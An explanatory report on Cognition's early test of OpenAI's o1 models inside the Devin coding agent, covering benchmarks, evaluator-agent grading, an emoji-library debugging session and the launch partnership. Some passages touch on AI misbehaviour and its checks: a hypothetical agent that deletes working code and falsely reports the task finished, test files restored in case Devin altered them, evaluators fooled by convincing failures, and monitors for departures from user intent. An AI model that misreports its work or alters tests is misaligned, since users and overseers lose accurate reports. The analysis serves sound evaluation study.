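# Cognition's Early Test of OpenAI's o1 in the Devin Coding Agent, September 2024

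## Devin, o1 and the early-access test

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released two language models, o1-preview and o1-mini. It presented the o1 series as reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The same day, the software company Cognition published an account of how both models had performed inside Devin, its coding agent. An agent is a system in which a language model plans a task, uses tools such as a command line and a web browser, receives the results and continues until the task is done.

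Most of the figures in OpenAI's own launch posts came from exams and programming contests, in which a model answers self-contained questions. Cognition's *A review of OpenAI’s o1 and how we evaluate coding agents* (2024) covered work that involves installing software, reading error messages, looking things up and changing course when a step fails. It was also an early report on the new models from an outside company with a working product that could use them. Cognition compared o1-preview and o1-mini with GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model of the time, and reported large gains on a private benchmark named cognition-golden. Each model was tested as the agent's base model, the general-purpose language model that Cognition supplied to it.

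### Cognition and Devin in 2024

Scott Wu, Steven Hao and Walden Yan founded Cognition, a San Francisco company, in the second half of 2023. All three had won gold medals at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for secondary-school students, and the founding team held ten such medals, according to Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024).

Cognition was a far smaller and less proven company when it tested o1 than it is today. At the end of March 2024, Mollman (2024) reported in *AI startup Cognition Labs, founded in November, seeks $2 billion valuation* that Cognition had no real revenue. It had raised $21 million earlier that year at a valuation of $350 million and was in talks at a valuation of up to $2 billion, which it reached in April. In December 2026, Cognition (2026) put its valuation at $78 billion and its revenue run-rate at more than $1.4 billion.

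Devin was Cognition's only well-known product. Wu (2024) presented it on 12 March 2024 in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* and opened a waitlist for early access. A user describes a task in ordinary language, and Devin works on it in a sandbox, an isolated computer with a shell (command line), a code editor and a browser. Devin reports its progress, and the user can correct it along the way. The venture capitalist David Sacks, whom Mollman quotes, liked this approach for new projects and said Devin was "gonna demo really well", but he expected work in existing code bases to be much harder.

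Cognition describes Devin as a "compound AI system" that relies on many separate model calls to plan, act, evaluate and use tools. For instance, one call might draft a plan, another might choose the next command, and a third might check the output to see whether the command worked. The quality of the result therefore depends on both the models and the software that connects them, and a new base model changes only the calls that Cognition routes to it.

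The version of Devin that customers used in September 2024 relied on models that Cognition had post-trained, or trained further, on its own data. For the o1 test, Cognition used a simplified version without these models, called Devin-Base, so that it could measure how changing the base model affected the agent.

### The launch score on SWE-bench

Six months before the o1 post, Cognition had supported its claims for Devin with a score of 13.86% on SWE-bench, a public benchmark directly relevant to Sacks's doubt about existing code. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (*SWE-bench*, 2023) built the benchmark from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) in 12 popular Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. They kept a change only if the project had accepted it, it resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request), and it came with at least one test that failed before the change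 and passed afterwards. This left 2,294 problems.

The system receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to produce an edit. The edit succeeds only if it passes every test for that problem. The average code base has 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files, while the average human fix touches 33 lines, so much of the difficulty is finding where to make the change.

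The early results were poor. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues when a keyword search chose which files to show it. Jimenez and colleagues found that even with room for 27,000 tokens of code (tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write), the search returned none of the relevant files in almost half of the problems. When the researchers gave Claude 2 exactly the files that the human fix had changed, it resolved 4.8%.

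Cognition ran Devin on a random quarter of the set, 570 problems, to save time. Devin received the issue and a copy of the code, with no hint about which files to edit, and had 45 minutes for each problem. Cognition deleted all later changes from the project's history and cut the link to the online repository so that Devin could not fetch the real fix. After each run, Cognition restored the test files, in case Devin had altered them, then ran the tests. Devin resolved 79 of the 570 issues, or 13.9%, with a sampling error of about three percentage points either way.

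The lead over Claude 2 is therefore much too large to be luck, but the two systems worked under different conditions. Claude 2 had to write its edit from a fixed selection of code, while Devin could search the whole project, run its own edit, read the errors and try again. Of Devin's successful runs, 72% took more than ten minutes. Cognition acknowledged that neither of the Claude 2 figures was "strictly comparable" with an agent's score. It also said that the models inside Devin, like those it was competing with, had probably seen code from these well-known projects in training.

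The all-tests rule could also be harsh. In one failed attempt, Devin had to add the same option to every dataset loader in the scikit-learn library. It updated several but missed two, so it failed the problem.

Cognition published the test code and Devin's edits for its March result, so outsiders could inspect them, whereas cognition-golden, used in September, is internal to the company. The March score of 13.86% measured the agent and its models together, with no way to tell how much each contributed. The o1 test came closer to separating them because Cognition changed the base model within one agent.

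The score is now outdated as a measure of coding ability. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best systems had reached 80.9% on a curated subset of the benchmark, and OpenAI stopped using that subset because some tests were flawed and the problems had appeared in models' training data.

### How o1 works

A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Willison (2024) recalls in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* that by 2024 developers had known for about two years that ordinary models did better on hard questions if the prompt told them to think step by step. Developers still relied on prompting to get this reasoning from GPT-4o, but OpenAI trained o1 to do it.

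OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1's chain of thought. The model attempts problems, the training process scores the attempts, and adjustments to the model make high-scoring behaviour more likely. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the model learns to correct its own mistakes, split difficult steps into simpler ones and try another approach when the current one fails. These abilities are useful in a coding agent, where an early misdiagnosis can waste all the steps that follow. OpenAI did not disclose the models' size, architecture or training details.

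OpenAI found that o1's accuracy on AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, rose smoothly with the amount of reinforcement learning and also rose with the time the finished model spent on each question. OpenAI plotted both curves with computation on a logarithmic scale, so each step along that axis multiplies the computation. A developer who uses a reasoning model therefore spends more time and money on each call to get more accurate answers.

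OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini but held back the full o1, which it described on the same day. The unreleased model achieved the best-known result, placing in the 89th percentile on the contest site Codeforces, while o1-preview placed in the 62nd. The smaller o1-mini went through the same reinforcement learning, after initial training that concentrated on science, technology and mathematics. OpenAI (2024) reported that o1-mini beat o1-preview on Codeforces but scored below GPT-4o on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. This made o1-mini a serious candidate for Cognition despite its size, at least for the parts of the work that need programming skill more than general knowledge.

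The table combines OpenAI's scores, the output limits Willison noted, and the launch prices from a DeepLearning.AI report, *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*.

| | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, single attempt | 9.3% | 44.6% | 70.0% |
| Codeforces rating | 808 | 1,258 | 1,650 |
| Price per million input tokens | $5 | $15 | $3 |
| Price per million output tokens | $15 | $60 | $12 |
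| Maximum output, in tokens | 16,384 | 32,768 | 65,536 |

### Launch limits for agent builders

The list prices understate the difference in cost. OpenAI bills the hidden chain of thought as output and, according to Willison, advises allowing around 25,000 tokens for it. A call to o1-preview that used the whole allowance would cost $1.50 in reasoning alone, compared with 1.5 cents for a 1,000-token answer from GPT-4o. The same reasoning on o1-mini would cost 30 cents. An agent may make dozens of calls in a single task.

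Delays add up in the same way. OpenAI warned in its documentation that a request could take from a few seconds to several minutes. Cognition found inference "multiple times slower" than with earlier OpenAI models, and OpenAI rates the model's speed as "Slowest" on its reference page, *o1 Preview*. A one-minute pause is a nuisance in a chat window, but fifty in a row would exceed the 45 minutes that Cognition had allowed Devin for an entire SWE-bench problem.

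The programming interface (API) also lacked features on which agents commonly depend. In its launch announcement OpenAI (2024) listed three:

- Function calling, with which a model returns a structured request to run a tool and the developer's software carries it out. Without it, a developer has to extract commands from ordinary text.
- System messages, which hold standing instructions apart from the user's own words.
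- Streaming, which delivers an answer piece by piece as the model produces it. Without it, the software waits for the complete answer.

Only developers in OpenAI's highest usage tier, which required at least $1,000 of spending, could use the o1 models through the API, and they were limited to 20 requests a minute. They also could not read the chain of thought. OpenAI said it hid the reasoning for user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring it for safety. Willison objected that developers who run a complex prompt can't see how the model reached its answer. This makes it harder for people building agents to find out why a run went wrong.

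OpenAI expected GPT-4o to be more capable than o1 in many common cases for the time being, and in its documentation it directed developers who needed function calling or consistently fast responses to GPT-4o. Devin uses tools throughout, so o1 was not an obvious fit. Cognition replaced GPT-4o only in what it described as key subsystems of Devin-Base, which it did not list, and expected full integration into its production system to take additional effort. It did not explain how it handled o1's missing features or whether the launch limits had applied to its tests.

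### The early-access arrangement

Only a few published sentences describe the arrangement. Cognition wrote that OpenAI had offered it early access to o1 and "the chance to provide feedback on its impact on our performance". By 12 September it had been testing both models "for the past several weeks", which suggests it started around August 2024, though Cognition gave no date. Cognition ended its post by saying it was "excited to partner with OpenAI on this release".

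Wu described a somewhat closer relationship in OpenAI's launch video. In the transcript on the subtitle site VoiceTube, he says that Cognition "worked closely with OpenAI on iterating on it" as well as testing and giving feedback. If the models were still changing during those weeks, the versions Cognition tested may have differed from the ones OpenAI released. Cognition names the models but gives no version numbers, so its account doesn't show whether they did.

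Others besides Cognition had early access. OpenAI had given a research version to the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. Willison notes that Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor, had also been trying out the models for some weeks.

Neither company disclosed the terms of the early access in its launch posts. It is not known whether money or free usage changed hands, whether OpenAI could read or approve Cognition's text before publication, or whether Cognition could have published a disappointing result. These gaps matter because both companies stood to gain from good news. OpenAI was launching a product, and Cognition was a young company that built on OpenAI's models and benefited from the association. The terms allowed at least some criticism, since Cognition reported the slower inference and found that o1-preview followed highly prescriptive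 instructions less consistently than GPT-4o.

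## The benchmark comparison: o1 and GPT-4o inside Devin

Cognition moved key subsystems of Devin-Base from GPT-4o to the o1 models and ran the agent on the cognition-golden benchmark. It reported "significant performance improvements" after the switch.

In Devin-Base, one general-purpose model replaced another. If the tools, tasks and grading stayed the same, most of a large change in the score should come from the model. The version of Devin that customers use would have been a poor choice for this test, because replacing one of its post-trained models with o1 would have removed the benefit of that training while adding the benefit of o1's reasoning, and nobody could have separated the two effects.

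The comparison is not a clean test of o1 against GPT-4o, because Cognition switched only some of Devin's subsystems and did not name them. The agent may have been a mixture, with o1 drafting the plans, for instance, while GPT-4o still chose the commands. A version that used o1 throughout might have scored higher, or it might have scored lower, given o1-preview's trouble with highly prescriptive instructions.

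Cognition also doesn't say whether it wrote new benchmark prompts for o1, or whether it put the same effort into the prompts for GPT-4o. The prompts matter because Cognition found that o1 often did better when asked for only the final answer, and that the repeated instructions common in prompts for older models made o1's results worse. Cognition had worked with o1 for only a few weeks, so better prompts might have raised o1's scores further.

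### The published scores

The only score Cognition gave in its text was 74.2%, for Devin [production], the version that customers used. It showed the Devin-Base results only as bars in a chart image, and their values are unconfirmed. Cognition therefore reported in its text that Devin-Base's score rose with o1, but not by how much.

The next day, an episode of the video series The Code Report misreported the result. In the transcript on VoiceTube, the presenter says that Devin "only solved 25% of problems" with GPT-4 and that with o1 "the chart went up to 75%". But the top bar, at 74.2%, shows the score of Devin [production], an agent built on Cognition's own post-trained models. Cognition had included that score "for reference" and had not yet fully integrated o1 into that version.

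A newsletter, Duo Discover's *OpenAI’s new “deep-thinking” o1 model crushes coding benchmarks*, repeated the mistake along with much of the video's script, telling its readers that Devin's success rate had "skyrocketed to 75%". The misreading made o1 look better than Cognition's own chart did, even though both the presenter and the newsletter suggested that Cognition might have inflated its private benchmark to help it raise money.

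The 25% is the presenter's reading of the GPT-4o bar, so it is not a confirmed score either. If it is about right, o1 raised the score by at most about 49 points, because the o1 results were below 74.2%.

### The Grafana dashboard task

The meaning of a point on this scale depends on the tasks and the grading. Cognition described one task, grafana-dashboard-metrics, in detail. For this task, Devin has to build a live dashboard with two existing programs: Prometheus, which collects measurements from a source at regular intervals, and Grafana, which displays them as charts.

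In the prompt, the user gives Devin the web address of a data feed and asks for a dashboard that displays all the metrics "on appropriate charts". The user suggests Prometheus and Grafana, links to a ready-made dashboard file that Devin "might want to use", and asks Devin to put the dashboard where the user can view it. Cognition left typos in the prompt because real users make them.

Cognition set up a small web server for the feed, with sample data that changes slightly every ten seconds. Devin needs a connection that keeps working, because a one-off copy of the numbers would soon be out of date. Devin gets a real Linux machine with root access (full administrative control) and has to install whatever it needs.

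In Cognition's example of an optimal solution, Devin first installs Prometheus and Grafana. It then edits the Prometheus settings so that Prometheus reads the feed every 15 seconds, sets a username and password for Grafana, and restarts both. Next it downloads the dashboard file, connects Grafana to Prometheus, imports the file and opens the dashboard to outside visitors. None of this requires difficult programming, but one wrong address in a settings file can leave every chart blank. Cognition rated the task as medium difficulty and said that Devin failed it most of the time.

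During the test, Devin can exchange messages with a language model that simulates the customer. The simulated user's only request in this task is that Devin set the password to "admin:your-secret-password-123". It makes this request when Devin asks about a password or, if Devin never asks, after Devin sends the final result. Devin has to work out that "admin" is the username and the rest is the password. The optimal solution starts with "admin" as both username and password, so Devin must change something it has already set up. In other tasks, the simulated user may reveal extra information when asked, which gives an agent a reason to ask when it is stuck. Devin had no such help in Cognition's SWE-bench test.

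When Devin has finished, an evaluator agent inspects the result. This is another agent, with access to the same browsing, shell and code-editing tools, and it works through a list of written criteria. Cognition published five for this task:

- The dashboard loads with the new username and password and contains more than five graphs.
- It has a line graph called "Average Queue Time by Pod (microseconds)".
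- It has a gauge called "GPU Power Total" with a reading within 10% of 170 kW, which means between 153 and 187 kW.
- Prometheus is running, and its logs show that it has been taking in data in real time.
- The Prometheus settings file points to the user's data feed.

The last two explain why Cognition wanted an agent as the grader. Devin can install Prometheus in several ways, and each leaves the program and its settings in a different place. A fixed test script would need a separate check for every possibility, while an evaluator agent can search the machine. Cognition prefers ordinary methods such as unit tests where they are enough, because they give the same result every time. The company did not say how many cognition-golden tasks rely on evaluator agents.

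The criteria are also stricter than the prompt. The user only suggests Prometheus, but Devin loses credit if it brings in the data another way. The two chart titles presumably come from the ready-made file, which the user also presents as optional. If Devin designed its own charts with sensible titles, the evaluator might mark two criteria as failed even though a customer might be satisfied. An agent can therefore gain points by treating suggestions as requirements, which has little to do with reasoning.

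The evaluator combines its findings into a score between 0 and 1, but Cognition did not publish the weights. If five criteria counted equally, a dashboard that met four of them would score 0.8, whereas an edit on SWE-bench that fails one required test scores 0. Devin could therefore have scored 74.2% by completing about three-quarters of the tasks and failing the rest completely, or by meeting about three-quarters of the criteria on every task and completing none, which would be much less useful to a customer.

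Cognition runs Devin several times on each task, has the evaluator grade each attempt more than once, and averages the scores. For example, if Devin made four attempts and the evaluator graded each three times, the task's score would be the mean of 12 grades. Averaging reduces the effect of random variation in both Devin's attempts and the evaluator's grading. Cognition did not say how many attempts or grades it used.

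Cognition also said it maintains the benchmark so that higher scores correlate with "correctness, speed, and good communication", but none of the five published criteria measures time. If other parts of the benchmark reward speed, o1 improved the score despite its slow responses. Otherwise, the score leaves out one of o1's main drawbacks for use in an agent.

### Training tasks, test tasks and the production score

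Cognition divided cognition-golden into training tasks, on which Devin practises, and test tasks, on which Cognition measures its performance. For both, Devin works in a realistic environment and an evaluator agent scores the attempt. Successful attempts at the training tasks are used for further training, so nobody has to label examples by hand.

Devin [production] had been through this process, and Cognition said it reached 74.2% "without ever having seen the evaluation tasks during training". That rules out its having memorised the answers, but the comparison with the o1 agents was still uneven. Unlike the o1 models, Cognition's models had practised on tasks from the same collection, probably with similar prompts, simulated users and grading criteria. They could have learned, for instance, that using the file a user offers usually helps.

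The training and test tasks could also be less separate than the split suggests. Cognition built some of the environments with its enterprise customers, on production code bases with millions of lines of code, where the tasks include large migrations and feature requests. It did not say whether any code base supplied both training and test tasks. If one did, Devin [production] could face a new task in a code base it had trained on.

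Cognition called the Grafana task an evaluation task, but also said that Devin can learn from the occasional runs that succeed. The task may belong to the training part, or Cognition may have been using "evaluation" loosely. It is unclear which version of Devin fails the task most of the time. If it is Devin [production], that version scores well below its 74.2% average on a task of medium difficulty, unless failed runs earn substantial partial credit.

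The fair comparison for o1 is therefore Devin-Base with GPT-4o, not Devin [production]. Devin [production]'s lead over the o1 agents combines the effects of different models, extra training, practice on similar tasks and a fuller version of the agent. The lead shows that Cognition could get a higher score from its own post-training than from a few weeks of work with a stronger base model. It does not show that Cognition's models reasoned better than o1, and it is little evidence of how well o1 would have done with the same training.

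### Sampling error and the missing details

Cognition published much less about this test than about its SWE-bench run six months earlier.

| | SWE-bench, March 2024 | cognition-golden, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 570 | Not stated |
| Time limit per task | 45 minutes | Not stated |
| Help during the run | None | Simulated user |
| Grading | Unit tests | Ordinary tests or evaluator agents |
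| Score for each task | Pass or fail | Between 0 and 1 |
| Material for outsiders to inspect | Test code and Devin's edits | Recorded sessions from two tasks |

Cognition's text also gives no error bars, costs or number of runs. The two recorded sessions, one of the Grafana task and one about a fault in an emoji library, show the kind of work involved, but they aren't enough to recalculate a benchmark score.

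The number of tasks matters most, because a small set can favour one model by chance. Suppose an agent's true average is 50% across all the tasks of this kind that Cognition might have written. Its score on any particular selection will typically differ from that average by about the standard error. For independent pass-or-fail tasks, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true average and n is the number of tasks. That is 7 percentage points with 50 tasks and 3.5 with 200. Partial credit usually makes the standard error smaller, so these figures are upper limits.

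If two models' scores each have a standard error of 7 points and the errors are unrelated, the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 10 points. Cognition presumably gave both models the same tasks, which reduces this error because an unusually hard selection lowers both scores. If the correlation between the models' scores across tasks is 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 7 points. With 50 tasks, chance would be very unlikely to produce a gain of 30 points but could easily produce a gap of 10 points between o1-mini and o1-preview.

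Tasks that share a code base add less information than this formula assumes. An agent that can't get a customer's software to run may fail all ten tasks that depend on it, and those ten results provide little more information than one. Running each task again doesn't help, because the tasks stay the same. Cognition has been more open about FrontierCode, a later benchmark of its own. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* lists 100 tasks in the main set and an average over five runs.

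Without cost figures, readers also cannot tell whether o1 was the best use of the money. o1-preview cost much more per call than GPT-4o, so a developer could have spent the same amount on several GPT-4o attempts and kept the one that passed the most checks. Cognition's evaluator agents could have chosen that attempt, but the company did not report a comparison of this kind.

The website *Reasoning Model Evaluations*, which collects results for o1 and similar models, lists Cognition's test as an internal evaluation that found an improvement. It warns that researchers tend to choose tasks where they expect a gain and may not report failures. Task selection is less of a concern for Cognition, which called cognition-golden its primary evaluation suite and so probably didn't assemble it to favor o1. The concern about unreported failures applies fully, since Cognition published on launch day as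 OpenAI's partner.

### Errors by the evaluator agents

Even a very large set of tasks would not correct for an evaluator's mistakes. Suppose the evaluator passes 90% of good work and 10% of bad work. An agent that truly succeeds on 30% of tasks would have a measured rate of 34%, with 27 points from good work and 7 from bad. An agent that truly succeeds on 50% would have a measured rate of 50%, with 45 points from good work and 5 from bad. The measured gap between the agents would be 16 points instead of the true 20.

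Errors of this kind make an improvement look smaller, so they can't explain Cognition's result. A grader that treats the two models' work differently could create a false improvement. Suppose both agents truly succeed on 30% of tasks, but the evaluator passes 10% of GPT-4o's bad work and 20% of o1's, perhaps because o1's failures look more convincing. GPT-4o would then score 34% and o1 41%, a gain of 7 points with no real improvement. Grading each attempt several times would not help, because the bias would be the same each time.

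The bias could also have led the benchmark to understate o1's advantage. Cognition found o1-preview less likely than GPT-4o to be confidently wrong, so GPT-4o's failures may have looked more convincing to the evaluator agents. Cognition did not name the model behind those agents. If it was one of the models under test, or a closely related model, it could have missed some of the same errors.

Cognition itself asked how anyone could trust one unpredictable agent to grade another. Its main answer was that, for most tasks, criticising a solution is much easier than producing one. The Grafana task supports this, because checking that a gauge shows about 170 kW is far easier than building the system that feeds it. Cognition also gives its evaluators detailed instructions and keeps the number of steps small. The argument is weaker for a large migration project, where a fault may be in code that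 no written criterion covers.

Cognition also tests the evaluators on sets of work whose correct verdicts it already knows. It measures precision, the share of passed work that is actually good, and recall, the share of good work that the evaluator passes. These are the right quantities to check, but Cognition did not report figures for either or the size of the sets.

Precision also depends on the agent's true success rate. In the first example above, recall is 90% for both agents, but precision is 79% for the agent with a 30% success rate (27 of every 34 passes are correct) and 90% for the agent with a 50% success rate. A precision figure from GPT-4o's runs would therefore not apply to o1's. Cognition would need to report how often the evaluator wrongly passed and wrongly failed each model's work.

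People at Cognition also continuously review the evidence that evaluators collect, such as a screenshot of the finished dashboard. Cognition described this as reviewing the "proof of success", so the review should be better at catching bad work that passed than good work that failed. Cognition did not report how often the reviewers disagreed with the evaluators. Its *Introducing FrontierCode* does report an error measure for FrontierCode, a false-positive rate 81% lower than the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark's.

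## Recorded sessions, Cognition's claims and OpenAI's use of them

Cognition chose the emoji session, one of its two published recordings, to show o1-preview outperforming GPT-4o. The user asks Devin to analyse the sentiment of a post on X using two Python libraries, textblob and text2emotion. Devin has to install the libraries from the command line, look up the post in its browser and write a script in its editor.

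Cognition designed the task so that Devin would run into this error:

`AttributeError: module 'emoji' has no attribute 'UNICODE_EMOJI'`

### The emoji error

An error of this kind means that code refers to a name that a module does not contain. Here, text2emotion's code refers to a name missing from the emoji module, a library of data about emoji characters. According to PyPI's *text2emotion*, the library's page on Python's public package index, text2emotion scores a text for five emotions (happy, angry, sad, surprise and fear) by counting the words that express each. Its developers released the last version on 2 September 2020, according to piwheels' *Text2Emotion* (2020).

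According to the change log on GitHub, the emoji library's developers then added warnings about features they planned to drop and later removed the old UNICODE_EMOJI dictionaries. The Linux distribution openSUSE packaged version 1.7.0, with the warnings, in March 2022 and version 2.0.0, without the dictionaries, that July (*File python-emoji.changes of Package python-emoji*).

Installing text2emotion did not require an older version of the emoji library. The openEuler Linux distribution's packaging file, *python-text2emotion*, lists emoji as a requirement without a version limit. An ordinary installation in the summer of 2024 would therefore have combined text2emotion code from 2020 with an emoji library that had dropped the dictionary two years earlier.

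The error message is misleading because it names emoji, which is working as its developers intended. Reinstalling or upgrading emoji would produce the same error. Searching Devin's script for a mistake in how it handles emoji would probably turn up nothing, since the script only has to call text2emotion. Cognition's solution is to install an older version of emoji with `pip install emoji==1.6.3`. The emoji developers had suggested staying on the 1.6 series to avoid the warnings, and Cognition pointed out that the solution was also on text2emotion's GitHub page.

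The hard part is deciding to look up a library that the message doesn't mention. After that, Devin only has to find the answer and run one command. Cognition reported that Devin with GPT-4o "would often make mistakes at this step", while Devin with o1-preview consistently reached the right conclusion by researching online. The session is therefore evidence about diagnosis and research, and it involves very little difficult programming.

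Cognition did not say how many runs it based "often" and "consistently" on. If o1-preview succeeded in five runs out of five, its true success rate could still be as low as 55%, because a model with that rate would have a 5% chance of five straight successes. Twenty successes out of twenty would raise this lower limit to 86%.

Cognition also picked this task because o1-preview did better on it. The example shows that o1-preview could solve a problem that GPT-4o often failed to solve, and it suggests how o1 might have raised the benchmark score. It doesn't show how common such problems are in customers' work, or on how many tasks GPT-4o did better.

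A successful session is also weak evidence of the usual result. In the other recording Devin builds the Grafana dashboard, and a reader who saw only that run could not tell that Devin usually fails the task.

### Five observations about o1

Cognition listed five differences between the o1 models and GPT-4o and gave no figures for any of them.

The clearest gains were in judgement. Cognition found that o1-preview often backtracked and considered other options before reaching the correct solution, and was less likely to be confidently wrong. With o1-preview, Devin was also more likely to find the root cause of a problem instead of treating its symptoms, especially when an error message had complex and indirect causes. The emoji session illustrates both points.

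These habits matter more in an agent than in a chatbot, because an agent acts on its conclusions before anyone checks them. An agent that blamed its own script for the emoji error might delete the emotion analysis, see the script run without errors and tell the user the work was finished.

Cognition did not explain how it observed the backtracking. OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought from developers at launch, so unless Cognition had special access, it was judging from the model's visible answers and Devin's actions.

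Changing the prompts is mainly one-time work. A developer moving from GPT-4o has to remove repeated instructions and requests to "think out loud". Devin makes many kinds of model call, and each may need its own revised prompt. The new prompts should be shorter and slightly cheaper.

Cognition also found that o1 needs denser context and is more sensitive to clutter. This is a lasting problem for an agent, because much of what it reads is clutter. Installing one package can print hundreds of lines, of which perhaps one explains a later failure. The agent's software has to shorten this text before o1 sees it, but cutting too much would also remove the useful line.

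Cognition presented o1-preview's less consistent handling of highly prescriptive instructions as a trade-off for its greater intelligence. For an agent, this inconsistency is simply a drawback. Software reads many of the model's answers and may need a command in an exact format, with nothing before or after it. Customers also give strict instructions, such as to leave a certain file alone. A model that usually follows instructions but sometimes departs from them is hard to build on, even if some of the departures are clever.

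Slower inference is also a drawback, though better judgement can offset part of it. Suppose each call to o1 takes three times as long as a call to GPT-4o. Devin would then finish sooner with o1 only if it needed less than a third as many calls. That could happen on the emoji task, where GPT-4o might spend dozens of calls on the wrong library. On a routine task that both models complete in the same number of calls, the user would wait three times as long. The wait matters less to a user who gives Devin a job and comes back hours later.

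Cognition promoted Devin's speed that month. McKay (2024), in *Cognition Labs' Devin gets Major Upgrades*, reported that the September version completed common tasks in up to 80% less time, partly because individual actions were faster and Devin got stuck in loops less often. McKay also mentions the o1 test, but these improvements were to the product customers used, not to Devin-Base.

### Claims about agents, self-evaluation and safety

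The post also made broader claims with less evidence. Cognition wrote of an "explosion of reasoning capabilities" and called agents perhaps the most natural products to build on it. It compared coding agents to robots, which also must explore their surroundings, work through long tasks and cope with unfamiliar conditions. Coding agents have an advantage over robots because their developers can copy the agent's environment, try several decisions in parallel and return to an earlier state.

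The benchmark gain in Devin-Base supports the narrower claim that a reasoning model helped one coding agent. Cognition predicted that o1 and its successors would improve Devin further.

Cognition also said that only a sufficiently capable agent system can evaluate its own work from the state of the machine when it finishes. For example, a dashboard may load or stay blank, and a log may show incoming data or errors. Cognition called this ability "interactive self-reflection" and described it as emergent, meaning that it appears only as systems become more capable. Once an agent has this ability, Cognition said, it can improve much more easily without human feedback.

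The mechanism is plausible because an agent that can tell its good attempts from its bad ones can supply its own training examples, and Cognition did train Devin on successful runs. But Cognition published no measurement of the threshold and did not say which models were above or below it, or whether o1 made a difference. It could have tested the claim by giving evaluators built on weaker and stronger models the same finished work, with and without access to the machine. A threshold would be supported if the stronger evaluators gained a lot from that access and the weaker ones almost nothing, while a benefit that rose steadily with model strength would suggest ordinary improvement.

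The phrase "without human feedback" also needs qualifying, because people design the tasks in Cognition's system, write the grading criteria and review the evidence that evaluators collect. The agent may not need a person to judge each attempt, but it still depends on human decisions about what counts as success.

On safety, Cognition said it had built mechanisms to model the user's intent and "coherent extrapolated volition", a term from AI safety theory for what people would want if they knew more and had thought it through. It said its systems automatically detect departures from this intent "across hundreds of millions of agent decisions". It also said it could run large numbers of simulated sessions to study rare failures and measure reliability before releasing a new version of Devin.

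The large number shows how much activity the systems covered. It doesn't show how many departures they found or missed, or how often they raised a false alarm. False alarms are a serious problem at this scale. Suppose Devin makes 200 million decisions and one in 10,000, or 20,000 in total, departs from what the user wants. A detector that catches all of these but also flags 0.1% of acceptable decisions would raise about 200,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in eleven would be real.

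Cognition did not say what it counted as a decision. If a typical session contained 200 decisions, 200 million decisions would amount to a million sessions. That is a lot for a product that, according to McKay, still had a waitlist, so many of the decisions may have come from simulated environments rather than customers' work.

None of these safety statements is specifically about o1. The post makes only one observation relevant to whether o1 follows a user's wishes, the unfavourable one about prescriptive instructions.

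### OpenAI's launch video

OpenAI used Cognition's work mainly as a testimonial. It made a short video with Cognition's chief executive, Scott Wu, titled "Scott Wu: OpenAI o1 & Coding" (VoiceTube, *Scott Wu*, 2024). Plushcap's list of OpenAI's YouTube videos includes it among more than a dozen about o1 from September 2024. Most of the others show the model itself working on tasks such as logic puzzles, a Korean cipher and a snake game.

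In the transcript on VoiceTube, Wu asks Devin to analyse the sentiment of a tweet with "a few different ML services". Devin makes a plan, has trouble fetching the tweet through the browser and gets it through an API instead. It then reports that the main emotion is happiness. This resembles the task in Cognition's post and may be the same one, but Wu doesn't mention the emoji error or the older version of the library.

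Wu calls o1 "just incredible at this kind of reasoning" and says viewers can "really see here how much this human-like reasoning makes a difference". The video doesn't include GPT-4o attempting the same task, so viewers can't compare the two models. Switching to an API when a web page fails to load is sensible, but GPT-4o might have done the same. The transcript contains no benchmark score.

The video also leaves out the drawbacks that Cognition reported in its own post, including o1's slow responses. Wu ends by saying that people will be able to turn ideas into reality "much faster and cleaner than ever before", though he may mean the whole process of making software rather than the model's speed.

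OpenAI did not name Cognition or Devin in its main launch announcement. The closest it came was suggesting that developers could use o1 "to build and execute multi-step workflows". It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI cited the cognition-golden result anywhere else.

OpenAI presented other early users in much the same way. OpenAI's *Tyler Cowen* (2024) combines a stock description of o1 with the economist's remark that, as far as he can tell, it has a good answer to any economics question. OpenAI's *Catherine Brownstein* (2024) has the same description and a quotation from a geneticist about keeping track of 20,000 genes. Neither page includes a measurement. Cognition was unusual in publishing a detailed account of its own as well as praise.

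### The partners' interests

OpenAI needed a convincing launch. Fortune (2024) reported on launch day that the company was trying to raise billions of dollars and faced growing competition, with Anthropic and Google also promoting their models' reasoning skills. A working product built on o1 let OpenAI answer anyone who doubted that high exam scores would carry over to useful work.

Cognition wanted customers, recruits and continued early access to new models. It was selling an enterprise version of Devin, and it ended its post with an invitation to apply for jobs. The chart also helped Cognition market Devin, since the production agent scored higher than any version of Devin-Base with o1. A customer could conclude that o1 was a major advance and that buying Devin was still better than building an agent on o1.

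Other companies working with OpenAI were at least as enthusiastic. In *Introducing OpenAI o1 for Cody*, Kukic announced that the software company Sourcegraph was adding the models to its coding assistant. Kukic wrote "That ends today" about language models' struggles with understanding, logic and reasoning.

General praise of this kind is weak evidence because a partner would probably offer it whether the model was excellent or mediocre. Suppose a launch partner would praise an excellent model 95% of the time and a mediocre one 80% of the time. If the two were equally likely to begin with, the praise would raise the chance that the model is excellent from 50% to only 54%. OpenAI also chose whom to film, and it would have had little reason to choose a company that found o1 disappointing.

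An admitted drawback is much stronger evidence, because a partner has little reason to invent one. Suppose Cognition would mention slow responses half the time if they were a real problem and 5% of the time if they were not. The same reader's confidence that the problem was real should then rise from 50% to 91%. The reports of slow inference and inconsistent instruction-following are therefore among the most credible parts of Cognition's account.

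Cognition's specific statements also deserve more weight than Wu's general ones because other people could test them. Anyone can install text2emotion with a recent emoji library and see whether switching to an older version of the library fixes the error. From launch day, developers with access to o1 could try shorter prompts and compare the results. The claim that Devin "consistently" solved the emoji task is harder to check because outsiders had no access to Devin-Base.

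## Tests by others and later coding benchmarks

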